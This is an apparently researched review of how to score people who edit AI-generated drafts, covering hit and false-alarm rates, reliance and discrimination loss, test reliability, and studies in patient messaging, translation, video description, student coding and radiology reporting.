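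The two levels therefore agreed about accuracy but only partly about reliance. One reason is that people judged the parts before seeing the AI's answers, so the score for the parts mainly measures their own fact-checking, even though He and colleagues call it a measure of appropriate reliance. Another reason is that RSR uses only claims that the AI got wrong and the person had judged correctly at first. The AI got three claims wrong, so each person's RSR was based on at most three cases, which makes it too unstable to correlate strongly with other measures.

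A true-or-false verdict on a whole claim also hides errors in the parts. Someone who judges each of three parts correctly 73% of the time, independently, would get all three right only 39% of the time. The final accuracy of these two groups was well over 60%, partly because a person can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason or take it from the AI. An editor can't get a whole paragraph right this way, because each wrong claim they miss stays on the page. The smaller facts in this experiment were also largely independent, whereas claims in a draft often depend on each other.

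### Separating how often from how well

A person can rely on an AI system about as often as they should and still follow it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores:

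1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's first answer.
2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the available information, and chooses the better answer each time.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
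4. The actual score is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the second and third scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the third and fourth is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so each is a share of the largest possible gain from combining the two answers.

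For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60. The baseline is 60. If the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, the benchmark is 100. The person follows the AI on 70 questions and scores 70. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI on 70 questions would choose all 60 where it was right and 10 where it was wrong, and would score 90. The reliance loss is (100 − 90) ÷ 40 = 0.25 and the discrimination loss is (90 − 70) ÷ 40 = 0.5, so the person lost twice as many points by following the AI on the wrong questions as by following it too often.

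Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. An explanation that only made people more cautious would therefore have helped little.

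The results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. When every question is different, the main estimate effectively assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer, so it overstates what a real person could achieve. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more conservative estimate that groups similar questions together.

Their measure requires the person's first answer, but a scorer can apply the same idea to drafts by comparing each person with a perfect editor who makes the same number of changes. A changed four claims in a draft with five errors, where a perfect editor making four changes would fix four errors and leave one. B changed nine claims, and a perfect editor who had to change that many would fix all five errors but spoil four correct claims.

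| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims, perfect editor | 20 | 20 |
| Correct claims, perfect editor making the same number of changes | 19 | 16 |
| Correct claims, actual | 17 | 14 |
| Loss from the number of changes | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| Loss from changing the wrong claims | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
| Net repair | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Subtracting the two losses from 1 gives net repair. The difference between A and B in this table comes entirely from the number of changes. This split is less refined than d′ and the criterion, but it is easier to explain to an editor and does not assume bell curves. It does assume that every change either fixes an error or spoils a correct claim, so the scorer should leave out harmless rewordings and treat failed corrections separately.

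### How many drafts a stable score needs

A's hit rate of 60% is based on only five errors, so its standard error is about 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 96 errors, or 20 drafts like this one, if the errors were independent.

Results for errors in the same draft usually aren't independent, because an editor who is tired or knows the subject well will miss or catch several of them. To allow for this, the scorer multiplies the number of errors needed by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per draft and *r* is how strongly results within a draft are correlated. With five errors per draft and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so a score that would otherwise need 20 drafts needs 36. Ten drafts with five errors each therefore give a more stable score than two drafts with 25 each.

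To rank editors, the scorer also needs to know the reliability of the score, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Peh and colleagues give the standard Spearman–Brown formula for estimating how reliability rises with the length of a test. If one draft has reliability ρ, *k* similar drafts have reliability *k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). A common target for reliability is 0.8.

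| Reliability of a score from one draft | Drafts needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 |

Peh and colleagues have no results from human candidates, so they can't say which row applies to their test. They expect low values because earlier research on practical tests found that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. Differences between markers add to the error, as does the AI's randomness if each candidate receives a newly generated draft. Giving everyone the same saved drafts removes the error from the AI's randomness. In their simulations, one careless mistake caused failure of the whole test when there was one task per skill, but the same kind of mistake averaged out when there were two shorter tasks per skill.

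Scores based on drafts from a single session may also look more stable than they are. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Scores from two halves of the same data agreed very well, but scores on most of the measures agreed poorly when the same people were tested again. Editing scores may be more stable, but a scorer can find out only by testing editors on different days.

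Even a large study may not support a ranking of individuals. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with a language model. Using a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each question, they found that the ability to answer alone and the ability to answer with AI are separate traits. They caution that, with only about 17 answers per person, this finding describes the group and not anyone's rank.

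They also reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that people varied almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who defers readily will score well when the AI is accurate and badly when it isn't, so their score with one AI system may not carry over to another. The choice of questions mattered too. The original experiment found that people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, that result held for two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of reviews but not for the law-school questions. A study in which hundreds of people edit the same three drafts has the same weakness, because it reveals little about any other drafts.

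### When the editor checks with another AI

In tests by Peh and colleagues, a model given the source corrected every planted error, so the score of an editor who checks with AI may measure the AI's performance rather than the editor's.

Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best low-effort strategy the AI floor of a task. A floor of 0.5 means that half of the people who lack the skill would still pass, and a test needs three times as many such tasks to be as precise as one whose tasks have a floor of 0. If the floor is close to 1, nearly everyone passes and a longer test doesn't help. Estimating a floor takes many runs because the model's answers vary. If the strategy fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be almost 45%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

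An organisation that only wants to know whether its documents are accurate doesn't need any of this. It can score the final versions and credit the result to the workflow, which includes the editor, the drafting AI and the checking AI. Peh and colleagues mark the submitted work this way because whoever sends a document is responsible for it, however they produced it.

Measuring the person requires an additional test, such as the one Peh and colleagues use. They lock the submitted work, switch off the AI and ask candidates questions about what they submitted. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes the candidate's own document, even where the document is wrong. This tests whether candidates understand their work, but not whether they could have found the errors themselves. To test that, a scorer can ban AI from the whole task, although Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that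 the best editors without AI won't always be the best with it.

A scorer can also run the checking AI alone on the same draft and compare its score with that of an editor who uses it. Suppose the AI fixes four of the five errors in the 20-claim draft and introduces none, for a net repair of 0.8. An editor who also scores 0.8 has made no visible improvement on the AI's work. Fixing the fifth error would raise the score by 0.2, and undoing one of the AI's good corrections would lower it by 0.2.

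## What studies of people correcting AI drafts have measured

Researchers have studied how people correct AI-written patient messages, translations, video descriptions, computer programs and medical reports. Most measured how many errors people missed or how much text they changed. Few counted the correct passages people spoiled, so readers can seldom calculate the false-alarm rate, which they need to calculate d′ and the criterion.

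### Errors that physicians missed

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician dealt with all four.

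Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed that error.

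For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the message unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft edited the message but left the error in. Counting any edit as a catch would credit 11 to 13 physicians with catching each error, when at most seven did.

With the message as the unit, the hit rate was therefore about one in three. The 14 sound drafts could supply a false-alarm rate, but neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project reports whether Biro and colleagues scored the edits to them. That rate would help test one of the study's explanations, that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If physicians spoiled 5% of the sound drafts, a hit rate of one third gives a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 1.0. They could then tell faulty drafts from sound ones to some extent but needed strong evidence before acting,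 and a lower criterion would catch more errors. If they spoiled a third of the sound drafts, d′ is 0, which means they could not tell the two apart, and a lower criterion would spoil more sound drafts.

After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, but these opinions are no substitute for the numbers above.

### Drafts that clinicians discarded

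In daily work, a clinician can also ignore the AI's draft and write a reply from scratch. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied messages at Stanford Health Care from October 2024 to January 2025. They built an AI checker that looks for 59 kinds of error and ran it on 1,570 drafts. It found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 drafts they discarded (0.69 per draft).

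These errors were in the drafts and may not appear in the sent replies, so the figures don't measure hits or misses. About 96% of the errors were in discarded drafts, so a scorer who studied only the drafts people used would overlook almost all of them. An error in a discarded draft could reach a patient only if the clinician made the same mistake independently.

Suppose two clinicians receive the same ten drafts, each with one error. Eight errors are obvious, such as the wrong patient's name, and two are subtle. Clinician E corrects the eight obvious errors and misses the subtle ones. Clinician F discards the eight drafts with obvious errors, writes accurate replies instead, and sends the other two with their errors.

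| | Clinician E | Clinician F |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts used | 10 | 2 |
| Hit rate on used drafts | 8 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Errors that reach patients | 2 | 2 |

Scoring only the used drafts makes F look incompetent, although both clinicians let through the same two errors. The clinicians at Stanford may have selected drafts similarly. Used drafts had fewer wrong names and less data from the wrong patient's chart than discarded ones. But a few subtle errors were more common in used drafts, including failures to send the patient for more urgent care. Two of the errors in the study by Biro and colleagues could have harmed patients in this way. The evidence for these increases is weak, because the largest was 1.1 percentage points, and one percentage point of 132 drafts is about one draft.

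Counting every discarded error as a hit would instead overstate how well clinicians detect errors, since a clinician who discarded everything would get a perfect hit rate. The checker found errors in only 307 of the 1,570 drafts. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so they discarded at least 1,131 of the 1,263 with no flagged error, which is at least 79% of everything they discarded. Many of those clinicians may have disliked the style or never opened the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in New York had an overall AI draft use of 19.4%. The system there also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no response, so an unused draft is often no evidence of anyone's judgement. A scorer should therefore report discarded drafts separately and check whether the clinician's own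 reply includes their correct claims before counting any false alarms.

The error counts are rough. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts agreed with only 44% of the checker's error labels, and the checker missed 42% of the errors the physician found. The checker also saw the same clinician's or department's earlier replies to similar messages, so it may have flagged some drafts for not sounding like the clinician, which is also a reason for the clinician to discard them. Chen and colleagues kept the patient's message, the draft and the sent reply for every case, so someone could still label the claims and work out what the clinicians corrected.

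### Translators working with highlights

The translation study by Sarti and colleagues comes closer to providing a full outcome table. It tested whether highlighting likely errors helps professional translators correct them. Of the 42 translators, 24 did the main editing task, and the others prepared labels or judged the results. The 24 editors all worked on translations of the same 64 English documents, 12 of them in Italian and 12 in Dutch. Each of the four conditions had three translators per language.

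One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights on text that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The third group's highlights came from an AI model trained on errors that people had marked, and the fourth group's came from the translation model's own uncertainty. The results for the 13 planted errors were as follows:

| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
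|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% |
| Earlier translators | 65% | 63% |
| AI trained on marked errors | 62% | 60% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Sarti and colleagues describe this as 16–20% more errors edited, by which they mean percentage points. The increase is more than a third relative to the group without highlights. However, each translator accounts for a sixth of a group's result, so one unusually careful or careless person could produce much of the difference.

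Highlighting every planted error did no better than highlighting about two thirds of them. Everyone working without highlights left three of the wrong acronyms unedited, while between a quarter and just over half of the people in the other groups edited them. But three of the six people without highlights edited an error that removed a negation, compared with two of the six who saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty, even though those highlights marked it in both languages. An unfamiliar acronym may be easier to check once it is highlighted, whereas a sentence with a missing "not" can still read well.

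These percentages are close to hit rates, but they may include failed corrections because the study describes the errors as edited or detected. They also don't count the correct text that translators changed.

### Why more editing can mean two different things

Highlights increased the total amount of editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch. Italian translators without highlights changed 5% of the characters, while those with highlights changed 12% to 16%. The Dutch figures were 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them.

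The Italian translators might have edited more because highlights helped them find errors (higher sensitivity) or because any highlighted text seemed to need a change (a lower criterion). The total amount of editing can't distinguish these explanations, because it includes changes to both wrong and correct text.

Sarti and colleagues made some progress on this by projecting the highlights onto edits from the group that never saw them:

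1. They took the highlights that one group had seen.
2. They laid these over the same passages as edited by translators who had seen no highlights.
3. They calculated how often those translators had changed the text inside the highlights, and how often they had changed the rest.
4. They compared the results with those of the group that had seen the highlights.

If people edit a passage much more often when they see it highlighted, the highlight is influencing them, but if they edit it equally often either way, the highlight marks something they would have changed anyway. As a check, the researchers also projected random highlights. Translators had changed text inside these only 1.1 to 1.2 times as often as text outside them, compared with 1.8 to 6 times for real highlights.

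The same figures give a rough signal-detection analysis. Treating the text that earlier translators had changed as wrong and everything else as correct gives:

| | Changed inside the highlights | Changed elsewhere | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, highlights hidden | 18% | 3% | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| Italian, highlights shown | 37% | 8% | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Dutch, highlights hidden | 28% | 11% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
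| Dutch, highlights shown | 26% | 6% | 0.91 | 1.10 |

The Italian translators with highlights changed about twice as much of the highlighted text and more than twice as much of the rest. Their d′ hardly moved and their criterion fell sharply, so they mostly became more willing to edit. The Dutch translators changed about as much of the highlighted text as before and roughly half as much of the rest. Their d′ rose, although they edited less overall.

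The highlights the Dutch translators saw were also the labels used to score them, so anyone who simply followed the highlights would get a higher d′. The scores therefore don't show that highlights made these translators better judges. There were also only three translators in each row, and neighbouring characters are not independent decisions. The planted errors would be a better test because their labels don't depend on what other translators changed, but Sarti and colleagues report the edit rates for these errors only for the two languages combined. If Dutch translators corrected more planted errors while editing less text, that would be good evidence of higher sensitivity.

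Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The differences between the groups' edits suggest that some translators were mistaken, although each group had different people.

Other translators in the study also marked the errors in 148 passages before and after editing, which provides most of the data needed for a full outcome table. Matching these marks would show which errors remained after editing and which were new. The main analysis instead reports quality scores and the number of errors of each type. Editing usually improved the quality scores.

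An earlier experiment on code has a similar limitation. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had 30 programmers correct AI-written code with different kinds of highlights. Highlighting the parts that other programmers had tended to edit made people faster and their edits more targeted, while highlighting the parts to which the AI model had assigned low probability gave no benefit. The researchers measured performance by the time taken and the number of tests the finished code passed. These results show whether highlights are useful, but a failed test doesn't show whether the programmer missed a fault or introduced one.

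### Beginners editing video descriptions

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* reports hits and misses for a few specific errors. Each of its 30 participants wrote one description from scratch and edited four AI drafts. Two drafts came from a simple instruction to describe the scene, and two from a system that followed professional guidelines.

| Problem in the draft | Type of draft | Editors who addressed it |
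|---|---|---|
| "Turn the paper 45 degrees", when the video shows 90 | Guidelines | 1 of 13 |
| A circle around the wrong part of a neuron | Guidelines | 2 of 15 |
| No mention of baking powder | Guidelines | 5 of 8 |
| No mention of baking powder | Simple | 1 of 6 |
| No mention of the amount of oil | Simple | 3 of 6 |

The origami draft with the wrong angle also described a horizontal fold as diagonal, and participants did correct that. Seeing that a fold runs in the wrong direction takes less attention than judging how far someone has turned a sheet of paper. The two edits to the neuron description may not both be hits, because one editor only removed the word "center" and the other wrote a more specific phrase that still differed from the professional describer's correction.

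Sixteen other participants described the same video without a draft, a comparison that most draft-editing studies lack. Fourteen of them included the baking powder instruction, which appeared prominently on the screen. People working from a draft that omitted it were less likely to include it, especially if the draft was poor. This is better evidence of over-reliance than a miss alone, since it suggests that many of the editors would have mentioned the baking powder if they hadn't been given an AI draft. The researchers offer another explanation for the result with the poor draft, that correcting its many other problems left editors less attention for the omission. The groups are small, and the researchers chose the example after examining the edits.

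The study also shows why a scorer shouldn't treat every deletion as a detected error. Participants deleted 719 clips (separate pieces of the description), and two researchers reviewed the reason assigned to each deletion. In 594 cases, the clip repeated something in a nearby clip. Only 19 removed something untrue or unsupported by the video.

The researchers give only examples of false alarms. Besides the edit that introduced ketchup, these include guesses that some participants added about what characters were thinking, such as a fear that someone might wake up. The researchers sorted text revisions by how much they changed the content but didn't check whether each clip's revised description was correct, so readers can't calculate how often people introduced errors into accurate descriptions.

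### Students repairing code

The DECODE dataset records programmers' edits without testing the code, but *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ran every AI-written program against hidden tests. The 917 participants, students in an introductory programming course in New Zealand, asked an AI model to write short programs. If a program failed the tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, another AI step tried to plant a small bug before the student saw it.

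Students could edit the faulty program or send the AI a new request. When a session began with a planted bug and the student chose to edit, 92% got the program working before making another request, compared with 63% for natural bugs. The median repair changed 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

Planted bugs may not always be easier than natural ones. The system planted these bugs only in programs that already worked, so each program was one small fault away from a solution. Natural bugs often came from unclear or incomplete requests, and fixing them could mean rethinking the program. Still, a scorer who tests editors only on small planted errors should expect a higher hit rate than the same people would achieve on the AI's natural errors.

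The 92% is closer to a repair rate than a hit rate, because the students already knew something was wrong. The course had warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the failed tests confirmed it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the faulty code had passed the visible checks, and programmers left most of the defects unresolved. The participants and tasks differed, but noticing that code is wrong may well be harder than fixing it after a test has failed.

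The figure also leaves out students who responded to the bug with a new request, as 31% did when the session began with a planted bug and 52% did for natural bugs. Like the clinicians who discarded drafts, these students may have differed from those who chose to edit, or may have faced harder problems.

A pass implies that the student fixed the bug and did no detectable damage, but a failure could mean that the student missed the bug, did new damage, or both. Testing each fix separately, as the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* does for AI repairs, would distinguish these cases.

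The system failed to plant a bug in about 490 of the 6,706 recorded turns and gave the student a working program instead. Pădurean and colleagues excluded those turns from their analysis of repairs. The excluded turns could have shown how often students damage correct code, although a student who has just seen every test pass has little reason to change anything.

### Errors left in the finished work

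Some studies count only the errors in the final version. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three radiology-trained readers write reports on 20 chest scans for *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. The readers started each report from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, and half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with AI drafts and 573 with templates.

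These results are useful to a hospital deciding whether AI drafts save time, but they leave the hit rate almost completely open. An average of 0.27 across 30 reports is about eight errors. If about 15 of the drafts had planted errors, they contained between 15 and 45 in total. All eight remaining errors could be planted ones that the readers missed, which with 15 planted errors would mean a hit rate of 47%. Or the readers could have fixed every planted error and made eight new ones, which would mean a hit rate of 100%. (Both figures assume that the planted errors were clinically significant, since the final count excluded minor ones.)

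Comparing the number of errors before and after editing has the same limitation. A review of AI-written clinical notes, *For the record*, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists in a newsroom edited AI-drafted scripts and turned them into short videos. The editor in charge of quality tried to trace the source of each remaining error, and attributed 11 of 15 major errors and 15 of 19 minor ones to the AI. The journalists had accepted these 26 errors and filmed the scripts, so each counts as a miss. But the study doesn't count the AI errors that journalists corrected, so it gives no hit rate. Some of the misses could also be false alarms, because the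 editor attributed any incorrect information in an AI-drafted script to the AI, even after a journalist had edited it. If the journalist had changed a correct fact to a wrong one, the error could be attributed to the AI unless the editor learned of the change when the two discussed the script.

Research on clinical writing often measures less than this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, and lists edit distance and message length as common measures. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports a similar limitation in earlier comparisons of AI-drafted notes, which typically give one score per note without showing what changed.

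In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians looked for errors in 356 AI-drafted notes and rated how much harm each error could cause. The study also analysed the vendor's figures for the percentage of text that physicians edited, but those figures don't show whether the edits fixed the errors.

### Studies that count damage as well as repair

Few studies report both corrected errors and damaged correct content. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a study of brain scans, is a clear example, but it reverses the roles of the person and the AI. It compared radiologists' diagnoses of 500 cases with and without help from the AI model DeepSeek-R1.

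| | Right with AI help | Wrong with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without AI** | 104 | 10 |
| **Right without AI** | 362 | 24 |

These four numbers are enough to calculate all the scores. The radiologists corrected 104 of 114 wrong diagnoses, or 91%, and made 24 of 386 correct ones wrong, or 6%. The study reports that 81% of the changes were improvements; this share is the edit precision. The errors were the radiologists' own and the AI helped to correct them, so the 91% doesn't show how well radiologists correct an AI's errors. But researchers could report draft editing in the same form, with the AI's draft in place of the unaided diagnosis.

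*RadMatch* (2026) used reports with and without planted errors, but its radiologists marked errors without correcting them. Two of the four radiologists read each report without knowing how many errors it contained. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they marked three errors and considered none of them clinically significant. Some of those marks may have identified real errors that had not been planted.

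When a report contained five to seven planted errors, the radiologists marked an average of 4.2. If each mark refers to one error, they missed at least 16% of the planted ones. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A scorer who weights misses by severity should therefore ask experts to rate the planted errors before the test.

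These radiologists found far more errors than the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, but they were asked to look for errors, and many of their reports contained several. The physicians were answering patients, and most of their drafts were sound. The two results can't show how much of the difference comes from the people, the kinds of error or the task.

### What each study reports

The table lists the main studies and the outcomes a reader can calculate from their published results. If a study reports the number of hits or false alarms but not the number of opportunities for them, the reader can't calculate a rate.

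| Study | What it reports | Outcomes a reader can calculate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Errors missed in four faulty messages | Hits and misses, by message | The summaries give no results for edits to the 14 sound drafts |
| Chen and colleagues | Errors in used and discarded drafts | None | Errors in the replies clinicians sent |
| Sarti and colleagues | Edits to 13 planted errors and to the whole text | Approximate hits and misses for planted errors | A split between surviving and new errors in the main analysis |
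| *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* | Corrections of selected errors, reasons for edits | Hits and misses for those errors | A count of correct clips that editors spoiled |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Whether edited programs passed all tests | Hits when the program passed | The cause of each failure, and edits to working programs |
| Acosta and colleagues | Significant errors in finished reports | None separately | Which errors were planted and which were new |
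| *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* | Errors left in news videos and their likely source | A count of misses | Errors that journalists corrected |
| *RadMatch* | Errors marked in faulty and clean reports | False alarms per clean report, and a minimum number of misses | Corrections, because nobody edited the reports |
| *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* | Diagnoses with and without AI help | All four | Editing of AI drafts, because the errors were the radiologists' own |
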